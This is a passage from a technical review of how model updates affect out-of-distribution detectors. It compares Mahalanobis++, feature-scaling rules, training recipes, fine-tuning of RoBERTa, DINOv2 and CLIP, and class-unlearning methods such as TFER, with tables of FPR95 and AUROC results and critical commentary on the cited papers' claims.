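φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β = 0 leaves the feature alone, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. A feature of length 16 gets length 4 at β = 0.5 and length 64 at β = −0.5. The best value varied widely across networks and unknown datasets, and was sometimes negative.

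Developers usually have no unknown images for tuning β, so Janiak and colleagues choose it from two properties of the familiar features. One is the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which features spread within a small neighbourhood. The other is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. They multiply the two, plot the product for values of β from −2 to 2, and pick the β at the most pronounced turning point.

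On 12 transformer networks, average FPR95 was 37.2% with the original lengths, 36.0% with unit length and 35.3% with the chosen β. Most of the improvement from unit length to the chosen β comes from two ViTs that unit scaling had made worse. On those two, the chosen β gave results almost identical to those with the original lengths. On the other ten networks, it beat unit scaling by an average of only 0.2 points. The rule for choosing β is therefore mainly useful for avoiding harm from scaling.

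A developer cannot tell from a rise in the product of the two properties whether an update has damaged a detector. Across networks, a lower product went with better detection. But when Janiak and colleagues vary β within one network, their rule usually picks the point where the product is highest. They acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within one.

In the same experiments, detection with a ViT pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet relied mostly on the directions with the least variance. Dropping low-variance directions, one of the remedies for a poorly estimated covariance matrix, would discard much of the useful signal in that model.

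### Fifty-six ways to train one network

Müller and Hein's 44 networks differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so it's hard to tell which of these matters. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and the data fixed. They collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and tested 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, ranging from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images. For detectors that needed statistics, they computed them from the training images separately for each network. They also tuned detectors with adjustable settings on a validation set that included OOD images, which is more help than most deployed systems would get.

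The table shows some of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and datasets.

| Training recipe | Classification accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Original ResNet-50 recipe | 76.2% | 89.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the classifier. AugMix and CutMix alter training images in other ways, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. The last two are modern recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy.

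Krumpl and colleagues report that detection improved with accuracy up to about the level of the original recipe, then declined as accuracy rose further. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, which is 1 when the networks rank in the same order on both measures and 0 when there is no relation, was 0.38 up to that level and −0.08 above it.

The fall in AUROC is a weak trend with some large drops. TorchVision 2 and timm A2 differ by one point in accuracy but 12 points in AUROC, so the training recipe matters far more than the accuracy it achieves. The rise in AUROC is also hard to attribute to accuracy itself, because most of the networks in that range were adversarially trained, and stronger adversarial training lowered both accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence of whether detection got better or worse.

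Krumpl and colleagues also examined how the recipes changed the features. Compared with the original network, TorchVision 2 cut the average feature length to about a third and the total variance to about a quarter. The share of values near zero rose more than a hundredfold. They call this compression, but the variance fell proportionally less than the squared length, so the TorchVision 2 features would probably be more spread out than the original ones after scaling to length 1. The loss of scale therefore can't fully explain the worse detection.

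The explanation is clearer for some detectors, such as ReAct, which clips unusually high feature values before computing an energy score. ReAct relies on a difference between known and unknown images that Krumpl and colleagues saw in the original network, but this difference changed steadily under the newer training recipes. With iNaturalist as the unknown data, ReAct's FPR95 was 16.8% on the original network, 40.5% with MixUp (which blends pairs of training images), 58.5% with CutMix and 88.6% with TorchVision 2. The FPR95 of the largest logit, used alone as a score, also rose from 30.6% to 77.5%.

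### Are distance-based detectors the fragile ones?

*Don't Break the Boundary* singles out distance-based and prototype-based detectors as highly sensitive to model updates. The results from the 56 networks suggest the opposite when the detectors are refitted. Krumpl and colleagues found that scores based on distances or feature statistics were typically more stable across training recipes than scores that depend on particular activation patterns. They recommend nearest neighbours, the relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, for networks with advanced training or strong regularisation. GRAM's average AUROC across recipes was 1.7 points below its result on the original network. The drop was 2.2 points for fDBD, which measures a feature's distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. A smaller check on four vision transformers showed the same pattern.

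SCALE, which rescales activations, had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, even though its results varied a lot with the recipe. The plain Mahalanobis distance is also missing from the recommended list, and Müller and Hein's results suggest why. The next table shows how much each detector's average FPR95 varied across their 44 networks.

| Detector | Average | Best network | Worst network |
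|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 19.7% | 95.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 21.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 17.7% | 52.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 25.8% | 77.8% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 22.6% | 95.9% |
| Energy with ReAct | 51.0% | 22.4% | 99.6% |
| Softmax confidence | 52.7% | 27.0% | 72.0% |

Plain Mahalanobis and energy have nearly the same range, although one uses distances and the other uses logits. Mahalanobis++ has the narrowest range and the best average. Plain Mahalanobis's poor results here come mostly from the contrastive ResNet-50, since the score's FPR95 was 63.3% or less on every other network. Sensitivity to the features therefore depends on the particular score, and a simple change to the score can remove much of it.

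Krumpl and colleagues measured this dependence by dividing the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of unknown data accounted for 34%. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, meaning that some detectors work well with some networks and not others. The choice of network alone accounted for 10%, and the choice of detector alone for 7%. Without the near-OOD datasets, on which nearly all detectors struggle, the pairing accounted for about a third of the variation.

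Distance-based scores have another advantage if an update makes the classifier less accurate. Known images that the classifier gets wrong are easy to mistake for unknown ones, especially when the score is softmax confidence. Its AUROC was 90.7% when the known images were correctly classified and 67.7% when they were misclassified. For nearest neighbours the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%, and for GRAM both were 89.7%.

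### Choosing a detector to suit the features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for measurable properties of a network's features that predict which detector suits it, so that a developer could choose one before any unknown inputs arrive. They compared 22 detectors on VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch in three ways, and on fine-tuned vision transformers. The known data came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They sorted the unknown datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the known data in CLIP's feature space.

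On the convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did best on the near group. On data farther from the training distribution, the best detectors included fDBD, the nearest-neighbour score NNGuide, and CTM, which compares a feature with the typical features of each class. On the vision transformers, most of the best detectors measured how much of a feature lies outside the main subspace or can't be rebuilt from it, as the residual in ViM does.

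These rankings varied with the degree of neural collapse, the tendency of features to bunch tightly around their class means while the means line up with the classifier's weights. The convolutional networks were strongly collapsed and the transformers weakly. Networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the type of training. The relation remained after Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier controlled for classification accuracy.

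They then trained a predictor on the VGG-13 networks. It takes eight collapse measurements and returns a shortlist of promising detectors. They tested it on ResNet-18 networks, measuring how far the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. This shortfall was 55% to 80% smaller than the shortfall for CTM, the strongest single detector.

That comparison makes the predictor look better than it is, because a shortlist of about eight detectors has eight chances to include a good one. The shortfall was about 36% smaller for near and middle data and 65% smaller for far data than with random shortlists of the same size, which are a fairer baseline. A developer would still have to choose one detector from the list. Random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones on ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers. The measurements may be useful after retraining a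 similar convolutional network, but they aren't yet a general guide.

Both this study and Krumpl and colleagues' rank fDBD and NNGuide highly. Logit-based scores led on near-OOD data for the convolutional networks, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Krumpl and colleagues, who recommend distance-based scores for their stability under heavily regularised training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier didn't test such training, and a detector that performs best under ordinary training can still deteriorate badly when the training recipe changes.

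The studies disagree more clearly about Mahalanobis++. Müller and Hein found it the best detector on average for CIFAR-100, with an FPR95 of 44.1% over eight networks, against 52.5% for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that it beat the plain distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformers, but rarely reached the leading group. They included strong detectors such as CTM and used a different performance measure, which may explain the difference. Their ImageNet results support Müller and Hein. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector in 34% of those comparisons, more often than any other, and the plain distance was best in 6%.

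### Replacing a network and updating one

These studies refit every detector, so they match one real kind of update, in which a developer replaces the old network with one trained using a newer recipe and refits the detector. Moving from the original ResNet-50 recipe to TorchVision 2 would raise accuracy by nearly five points but make ReAct almost useless on iNaturalist, so the developer would need a different detector.

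Comparing separately trained models can't show what happens when a deployed network is updated but its detector isn't. The 17th feature in one separately trained network has no particular relation to the 17th in another, so class means from the first are meaningless in the second. An update starts from the existing weights, so many features may stay close to where they were. The old statistics could then remain partly right, or a small shift in many directions could make them fail badly.

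The stability rankings also don't apply to detectors that use statistics from an older network. Nearest-neighbour detection held up well across training recipes because Krumpl and colleagues rebuilt the feature bank for each network. It could behave quite differently with an outdated bank.

The algebra gives one reason to expect Mahalanobis++ to tolerate some updates better than the plain distance, even without refitting. Suppose an update doubles every feature in the two-class example. A familiar input at the centre of the right-hand class moves from (3, 0) to (6, 0). Its squared distance from the old mean is now 9, so a plain detector with the old threshold of 5.99 rejects it. Mahalanobis++ uses only the direction of the features, which has not changed, so its score stays the same. The same holds for any change in length, even one that differs from image to image, but an update that rotates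 the features would leave the old means pointing in the wrong direction.

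## Experiments on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a network's existing weights, so researchers can test detection on the same network before and after the update. Most of these experiments refit the detector to the updated features, so any loss they report remains after refitting. The results depend mainly on where the unknown inputs come from. Fine-tuning usually makes a detector better at detecting new classes within the same kind of data, but often worse at detecting data from a different source.

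### RoBERTa before and after

Two studies from 2023 found this pattern in RoBERTa-base, a language model that is small by current standards, with 110 million parameters. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, fitted detectors to the pretrained model's features, fine-tuned the model for ten epochs and refitted the detectors. Their main known dataset was 20NewsGroups, which contains online discussion posts sorted by topic. The unknown texts came from seven other datasets, including film reviews and image captions. With the pretrained features, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven and 1.2% on the other. After ordinary fine-tuning to predict the topic, its FPR95 ranged from 8.7% to 28.5%.

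The result reversed when the known and unknown texts came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues split NewsCategory, a set of news items, into known and unknown topics. The table gives the FPR95 of the refitted Mahalanobis detector.

| Known texts | Unknown texts | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20NewsGroups | RTE (sentence pairs for testing logical inference) | 0% | 28.5% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | SST-2 (short film reviews) | 0.4% | 61.8% |
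| NewsCategory, some topics | NewsCategory, other topics | 93.9% | 46.7% |

The pretrained features formed one compact cluster for each dataset. The class means of 20NewsGroups were only 1.5 degrees apart, and a typical post lay 4.3 degrees from its own class mean. These features easily separate the posts from film reviews but barely separate one topic from another. One epoch of fine-tuning moved the class means 91 degrees apart, with posts about 20 degrees from their own class means. According to Uppaal and colleagues, texts from other sources then fall in the gaps between the class clusters they most resemble.

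The gain from fine-tuning on NewsCategory depends partly on the detector. The Mahalanobis detector assumes that each class forms a cluster, and Bolluyt and Comaniciu point out that this assumption depends on the network having learned to classify. With pretrained features, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 55.0%, compared with 81.6% for nearest neighbours. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 87.7% and 92.5%, gains of about 33 and 11 points.

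Uppaal and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with a contrastive loss and with an added task of predicting missing words. Both harmed detection of text from other sources about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Their NewsCategory figures for contrastive and ordinary fine-tuning are identical, which looks like a copying error, so it's less certain that contrastive fine-tuning helps on that dataset.

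Longer fine-tuning harmed detection more. With 20NewsGroups as the known texts and RTE as the unknown texts, AUROC fell from 95.5% after one epoch of the word-prediction variant to 91.9% after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore suggest stopping early. Training only the output layer would leave the features unchanged, but accuracy reached only 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

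### What RoBERTa's features lost

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eight pairs of datasets and looked for the cause. In four pairs, the unknown texts came from a different source but had the same set of labels, as with long and short film reviews. In the other four, they belonged to new classes from the same source. The table gives the average FPR95 for Mahalanobis detectors, each using statistics from the network it was tested on.

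| Network | Different source | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned, output layer learning ten times faster | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned after linear probing | 60.3% | 41.6% |

Nearest-neighbour detectors gave almost the same figures for the first two rows, so the trade-off isn't peculiar to the Mahalanobis distance.

To see what the features had lost, Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict two general properties of a sentence from them: its length, and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the short film reviews of SST-2, the probes became less accurate, and the detector got worse at ranking long IMDB reviews as unfamiliar. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens (words or word pieces) and SST-2 reviews 19, so length alone would separate most of them, but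 the model doesn't need length to judge whether a review is positive.

This is a correlation, but the last row of the table supports a causal link. Linear probing before fine-tuning, which Kumar and colleagues recommend because it distorts features less, recovered about 21 of the 51 points lost on different sources. It also reduced the gain on new classes.

The loss matters more in some applications than in others. A short film review is still positive or negative, so some developers would want the classifier to answer instead of flagging it. Chen and colleagues argue for flagging such texts in safety-critical uses, because accuracy on them tends to drop sharply.

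The paper's remedy, GNOME, keeps the pretrained model alongside the fine-tuned one and combines their distance scores. Its average FPR95 over the eight pairs was 8.1 points lower than the best earlier method's.

### Tuning the prototypes of a vision-language model

In CLIP, developers can tune the class prototypes without changing the image features. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tested four ways of doing this with 16 labelled images per class:

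- **CoOp** replaces the words "a photo of a" before each class name with vectors learned from the images.
- **CoCoOp** also adjusts those vectors for each new image.
- **TipAdaptor** adds a comparison with the stored features of the labelled images.
- **TipAdaptorF** trains those stored features as well.

CoOp and CoCoOp keep both of CLIP's encoders frozen, so the image features don't change and stored features remain valid. In effect, the two methods refit the prototypes to the labelled images.

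All four methods improved detection when the known data was Caltech-101, a varied set of object photographs, but the size of the improvement depended on the score. The table gives the average FPR95 over four unknown datasets for two scores, the largest cosine similarity to any prototype and MCM, which first applies a softmax to the similarities.

| Tuning method | Largest similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|
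| None | 38.0% | 15.3% |
| TipAdaptor | 13.9% | 6.2% |
| TipAdaptorF | 14.8% | 6.1% |
| CoOp | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| CoCoOp | 5.9% | 5.0% |

CoCoOp therefore cut FPR95 by 32 points with one score and by 10 with the other. The softmax temperature also affects FPR95. For a smaller CLIP model tuned with CoOp, FPR95 was 6.2% with MCM at a suitable temperature and 26.4% with the same formula at CLIP's default.

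The other small datasets provide less evidence about the effect of tuning. When the known classes were pet breeds or car models, FPR95 was already close to zero before tuning, because the unknown images showed scenery, textures, plants and wild animals.

Ming and Li conclude that this kind of tuning "does not deteriorate pre-trained features", which is expected because the encoders were frozen. The result shows that better prototypes improve detection, but not what happens when a developer fine-tunes the image encoder itself.

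### Neural collapse and training on a single domain

As training on a classification task continues, the features of each class converge to their mean and the class means become equally far apart, which is called neural collapse. With C classes, the features then vary along only C − 1 directions. For example, 2,048-dimensional features in a network with six classes would vary along only five directions.

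Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, argue that this does particular harm when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures. The labels don't depend on the properties that every slide shares, so the network doesn't need to represent them to predict the labels. But those properties distinguish a slide from a photograph of a street. Yang and colleagues call this loss of information domain-sensitivity collapse. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a similar argument and reports an FPR95 of 38.9% on images from other domains for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on single domains.

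In a linear model, training can remove all the information that distinguishes some unknown inputs from known ones. Each input is x = y·a + s, where y is the label (1 or −1), a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. A matrix A turns x into the feature Ax. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty on large weights. Any part of A that responds to directions at right angles to a adds to the penalty without improving accuracy, so the best A has no such part. If an unknown input differs from a known one by a shift δ at right angles to a, then Aδ = 0. The two inputs therefore have the same feature, and no detector that uses only that feature can separate them.

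This is consistent with the gradient argument of Kumar and colleagues, which assumes no penalty on weights. In their argument, fine-tuning leaves features unchanged along directions that the training data don't cover. With a penalty, each training step shrinks the unused weights a little, and the gradient doesn't restore them.

Yang and colleagues measure the collapse by effective rank:

r = exp(−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ)

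Here pⱼ is the share of the features' total variance along direction j. If two directions share the variance equally, r is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, r is about 1.4.

They also offer a theorem that limits how much nearest-neighbour scores can differ between known and unknown inputs. The class subspace is the set of directions that separate the classes. If the part of a feature outside this subspace has an average squared length of at most τ² for both known and unknown inputs, and the two kinds of input differ by ε inside the subspace, then their scores differ by at most about ε + 4τ².

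The bound is too tight as stated. Suppose known features lie entirely in the subspace, and unknown features are the same except for an added part of length 0.1 outside it. Their scores then differ by 0.1, but the bound allows only 0.04. A small difference in scores also needn't mean poor detection. In this example, every known input scores 0 and every unknown one scores 0.1, so the ranking is perfect.

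### DINOv2 before and after

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. On eight single-domain datasets, Yang and colleagues fitted one Mahalanobis detector to the network's frozen features and another to its features after fine-tuning. They count unknown inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as unknown.

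On images from other domains, average FPR95 rose from 1.1% with frozen features to 22.3% after fine-tuning. On new classes from the same domain, it fell from 81.2% to 68.3%. RoBERTa showed the same trade-off, also with refitted statistics. Yang and colleagues also report that effective rank falls during fine-tuning while FPR95 tends to rise.

Results varied widely between datasets. After fine-tuning, FPR95 on other domains averaged 43.5% for the four datasets of ordinary photographs (food, rocks, yoga poses and waste) and 2.4% for microscope slides of two tissues, satellite images and greyscale clothing pictures. On the colon slides, it fell from 0.35% to 0.06%. Most of the unknown images were everyday photographs, which differ less from food pictures than from slides. The gain on new classes was just as uneven, with most of it coming from the colon slides and the satellite images.

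### A teacher that preserves the lost directions

The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, makes a network keep information that its labels don't require. A frozen copy of DINOv2 serves as the teacher, and the network being trained is the student. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the teacher's feature u(x) for each training image, the teacher's mean for each class, and its overall mean μ.
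2. Subtract μ from the feature and remove the directions that separate the class means: u_dom(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ), where P projects onto those directions.
3. Train a small extra network h to predict u_dom(x) from the student's feature z.
4. Adjust the student to reduce L = L_class + λ(1 − cos(h(z), u_dom(x))), where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ is normally 1.
5. Discard the teacher and h once training ends.

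The student can reduce the added loss only if its features contain enough information to predict the teacher's features. After training, the student runs at its usual speed, and any detector can use its features.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. FPR95 is for a Mahalanobis detector fitted separately to each network and tested on images from other domains.

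| Known data | Classes | Effective rank, ordinary | Effective rank, guided | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon slides | 6 | 5.2 | 12.1 | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Kidney slides | 5 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 15.9 | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 18.0 | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 117.1 | 52.2% | 35.2% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 47.0 | 30.2% | 31.7% |
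| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 64.9 | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 389.3 | 46.5% | 33.9% |

After ordinary training, six of the eight networks had an effective rank close to the number of classes, as the theory predicts. The other two, trained on waste and rock images, needed more directions because those images vary so much within each class.

But effective rank predicts detection performance poorly. The kidney network had collapsed almost completely and still had the lowest FPR95, while the rock network had by far the highest rank and the second-worst FPR95. Guided training raised the yoga network's rank tenfold without improving detection. Yang and colleagues say detection improves in proportion to the gain in rank, but their chart of this relationship leaves out food, yoga and waste.

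Some of these failures may come from estimating the covariance matrix with too few images. The rock network had only 1,245 training images for features with 2,048 dimensions, so its matrix had no ordinary inverse. The yoga and waste networks had about 2,300 images each, which is barely enough. This problem can't explain the losses in DINOv2, whose features have only 384 dimensions and worked well on the same images before fine-tuning.

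The overall benefit for ResNet-50 is also uncertain. In the paper's main results, average FPR95 fell by 11.6 points, from 25.6% to 13.9%. In the eight appendix rows above, the average fell by only about 7 points, from 22.5% to 15.6%. Guided training still helped on six of the eight datasets. Classification accuracy rose by nearly 8 points on rocks, fell by 4 on yoga poses and hardly changed on four of the others.

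For the fine-tuned DINOv2, guided training lowered average FPR95 on other domains only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher identical to the student's starting point provides little new information. But the frozen teacher had an FPR95 of 1.1%, so fine-tuning had removed much that the teacher still represented. The method therefore hasn't solved the case that matters most here, where a developer fine-tunes a good general-purpose network and wants it to keep its original sensitivity.

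### Newer language models

Later work on larger language models has not repeated the 2023 comparison. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) come closest in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They fitted a Mahalanobis detector with a single overall mean to frozen features from Qwen3, a family of language models, and compared its performance with published results for BERT, an older model similar to RoBERTa.

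| Model | AUROC on CLINC150 | AUROC on SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| BERT, best fine-tuned version | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, frozen | 90.3% | 95.1% |

The unknown inputs for CLINC150 are requests outside the known categories, and those for SST are texts from other sources. The larger model did much better on new categories, where frozen RoBERTa features had been weak. A developer with a strong enough pretrained model may therefore gain less from fine-tuning. Barkley and colleagues didn't fine-tune Qwen3, though, so their results don't show how an update would affect it. The fine-tuned BERT versions also learned without the task's class labels, unlike the RoBERTa classifiers.

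Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond fine-tuning*, trained a larger model, Llama2-7B, on medical exam questions using low-rank adapters, small added matrices that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. A Mahalanobis detector fitted after fine-tuning to the model's last-layer features had an AUROC of 99.7% on computer science questions but only 31.2% on anatomy questions, which means anatomy questions tended to score as more familiar than the medical exam questions. With features from the adapters, AUROC on anatomy was 73.3%. The adapter features came from all 32 layers, which may account for some of the gain. The paper has no matching test of the model before fine-tuning.

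The same paper contains a rare test of detector statistics from before further training. Salimbeni and colleagues fitted a detector after 500 training steps, continued training, and measured how well the old detector distinguished the medical questions' new features from their old ones. With last-layer features, AUROC passed 80% after another 1,000 steps, and adapter features were even more sensitive. The questions hadn't changed, so the detector was picking up only feature drift. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 80% would mean that a threshold that rejected 5% of familiar questions before the extra training rejected about 32% afterwards.

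Salimbeni and colleagues treat this as a useful warning for customers whose supplier changes a model without telling them. It would be a serious fault for anyone relying on the detector to find unfamiliar questions. The researchers didn't test how well the old detector still caught unknown inputs.

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) also uses adapter features to monitor fine-tuned language models. It draws boxes around groups of familiar features and adds a training loss that keeps paraphrases of a question close together, so that the monitor doesn't reject a reworded question. It proposes a detector for fine-tuned models rather than measuring the effects of fine-tuning. None of these studies repeats the RoBERTa comparison on a current large language model.

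### Which losses refitting can repair

Refitting can repair the false alarms in the Llama2 test, because they would come from an outdated mean and covariance.

The losses in RoBERTa and DINOv2 remained after refitting, but the information may still have been present and detectable with another score. In the collapsed ResNet-50 for kidney slides, FPR95 on other domains was 79.2% with the energy score, 31.5% with nearest neighbours and 3.7% with Mahalanobis. The network still represented the difference between slides and other pictures, probably in directions with very little variance, which the Mahalanobis distance magnifies. The detector estimated those small variances from about 108,000 images, and a refit with only a few thousand could lose the signal.

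If training has completely removed a difference from the features, as in the linear model, refitting or changing the score can't recover it. Li and colleagues call such errors irreducible. RoBERTa's drops in detection performance on texts from other sources seem closer to this case, since Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours failed equally badly and the probes for sentence length also got worse. When the information is missing from the features, it has to come from another network. GNOME uses the original pretrained model, whose old statistics remain correct because its weights never changed.

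## Experiments on removing classes from a trained model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Class unlearning aims to make the model forget whole classes and keep the others. The reference method is to train a new network on the remaining data, but that is slow, so most methods briefly update the old weights instead.

After classes are removed from a trained model, a distance-based detector should flag inputs from those classes and still flag the unknown inputs it caught before. Peng and colleagues measured both in *Don't Break the Boundary*.

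### Gradient ascent and random relabelling

Ordinary training changes the weights θ in small steps that lower the loss L. Gradient ascent reverses the sign for images of the forgotten classes, so that each step of size η raises their loss:

θ ← θ + η ∇L

Random relabelling keeps the ordinary rule but gives each forgotten image a random label.

Gradient ascent and random relabelling can both run without the retained images, but the model can then lose accuracy on the remaining classes. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) removed 4 of the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet. Without those images, test accuracy on the other classes fell from 74.5% to 65.3% with gradient ascent and to 67.2% with random relabelling. When the model was also trained on retained images during the updates, accuracy stayed above 74% with both methods.

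A small example shows where the two methods send forgotten features. Suppose a prototype-based network has cats at 0 degrees on a circle, foxes at 120 and dogs at 240, with a temperature τ of 0.1. The developer wants to remove foxes, and one fox picture has its feature z at 100 degrees. The gradient of its loss is

∇L = (1/τ) (Σⱼ P(j | z) μⱼ − μ_fox)

Gradient ascent moves the feature in this direction, away from the fox prototype and towards the prototypes of the most probable classes. If the feature can move freely, it passes the cat prototype and settles 30 degrees beyond it. The fox's feature is then much closer to the cat prototype than it was at 100 degrees.

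If random relabelling turns half the foxes into "cat" and half into "dog", the two pulls balance at 300 degrees, 60 degrees from each prototype. With 80 retained classes instead of two, a point equally similar to all of them is not very similar to any. Random relabelling then resembles training a model to have low confidence on outlier images, which often improves detection of unknown classes.

### Turning a forgotten class into an unknown one

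Peng and colleagues argue that unlearning methods are designed only to lower accuracy on the forgotten classes, without regard to the feature boundary that a detector needs. They say that gradient ascent and noisy fine-tuning make forgotten and retained classes overlap, and that the model then fails completely on unknown inputs. They propose that a forgotten class should become out-of-distribution, and that researchers should judge unlearning by how well a detector rejects that class.

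Their method, TFER (total free energy repulsion), starts from a network with several von Mises-Fisher prototypes per class. The score of class j for a feature z is the logarithm of PALM's weighted mixture, without the constant Z(κ):

Lⱼ(z) = log Σₖ wₖ exp(κ pₖᵀz)

For each forgotten image, training lowers the repulsion loss

L_push = log Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ(z))

where the sum covers only the retained classes. This is the energy score with its sign reversed, so lowering it raises the image's energy. For each retained image of class y, training lowers an anchoring loss that keeps the feature near its own prototype. It has the form of CIDER's compactness loss, with only the retained classes in the softmax:

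L_pull = −log P(y | z)

The total is λ L_push + L_pull, where λ sets the strength of the repulsion.

In the circle example, repulsion moves the fox picture from 100 degrees to 120, the position of the old fox prototype, because that is the farthest point from both cats and dogs. If any number of classes have one prototype each, equally spaced, and the developer removes one class, that class is already as far from the others as it can get, so deleting its prototype from the detector would be enough to make it unknown. Real classes are less evenly spaced, so repulsion may have a larger effect on a class such as leopards, which lies close to tigers.

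The anchoring loss depends only on the angles between features and prototypes. If the prototypes move during the update, the retained features can move with them without increasing this loss, and class means stored before the update may then be wrong.

### Are the gradients better behaved?

Peng and colleagues claim that repulsion is more stable than gradient ascent because its gradient is bounded. With respect to a feature, the gradient is

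∇L_push = Σⱼ αⱼ ∇Lⱼ(z), where αⱼ = exp(Lⱼ(z)) / Σᵢ exp(Lᵢ(z))

The weights αⱼ are positive and sum to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the retained classes' gradients and can't be longer than the longest of them. With prototypes of length 1, its length is at most κ.

They contrast this with gradient ascent, whose gradient they say can grow without limit. On the sphere, however, its length is at most 2/τ, because the formula in the fox example subtracts one prototype from an average of prototypes. This is twice the limit for repulsion when κ = 1/τ. Neither limit covers the gradient with respect to the network's weights, which also depends on the earlier layers. The more useful difference is in direction, since gradient ascent can push a forgotten image towards a retained class, while repulsion pushes it away from every retained class.

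### Low-rank adapters

TFER trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a correction to a frozen weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d and k. For a 512 × 512 matrix and r = 4, the adapter has 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. Peng and colleagues put adapters in the last block of the network and in the projection head, which reduced the trainable numbers from 21.6 million to 0.24 million.

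They also say, incorrectly, that the low rank limits the size of the update. Doubling B doubles the correction without changing its rank, so the rank limits only the number of directions in which the weights can change. The adapters do make the update reversible, since removing them restores the original network. *Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2024) had already used adapters to remove classes, and *Practical Continual Forgetting for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2025) added a prototype loss.

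### How much detection changed on CIFAR-100

Peng and colleagues removed 5, 10, 15 or 20 random classes from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and ran each method for 25 or 50 epochs. They scored inputs mainly with the Mahalanobis distance and tested five external datasets. The table shows FPR95 after removing 20 classes with 50 epochs, with the average AUROC and the accuracy on retained classes below.

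| Unknown data | Before removal | Gradient ascent | Random relabelling | TFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.6% | 23.0% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Places365 | 68.7% | 75.0% | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| LSUN | 21.9% | 64.9% | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| iSUN | 72.9% | 53.6% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Textures | 39.0% | 65.6% | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| Average FPR95 | 41.0% | 56.8% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Average AUROC | 89.3% | 86.2% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
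| Retained accuracy | 73.9% | 73.8% | 75.8% | 76.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, traditional unlearning causes a "catastrophic loss" of the ability to recognise anomalies. This fits gradient ascent on LSUN, where the share of unknown images accepted as familiar nearly tripled. It doesn't fit gradient ascent's average result, a fall of about three points in AUROC, or random relabelling, which slightly improved average detection. Gradient ascent left accuracy on the retained classes almost unchanged, so that measure didn't reveal the damage to detection.

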